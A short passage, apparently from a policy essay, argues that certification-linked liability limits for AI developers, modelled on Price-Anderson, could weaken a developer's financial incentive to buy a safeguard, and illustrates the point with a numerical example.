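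Legal protection that came with a certificate could remove a developer's financial reason to buy a safeguard. Kierans and colleagues suggest following Price-Anderson by limiting the liability of AI companies that adopt rigorous safety standards, to encourage them to join. But if the developer in the example owed others no more than $50 million, the $1 million safeguard would be worth only $0.9 million to it. With complete immunity, that value would fall back to $0.4 million. A certificate that gave this much protection would therefore have to require the safeguard itself and test that it worked.
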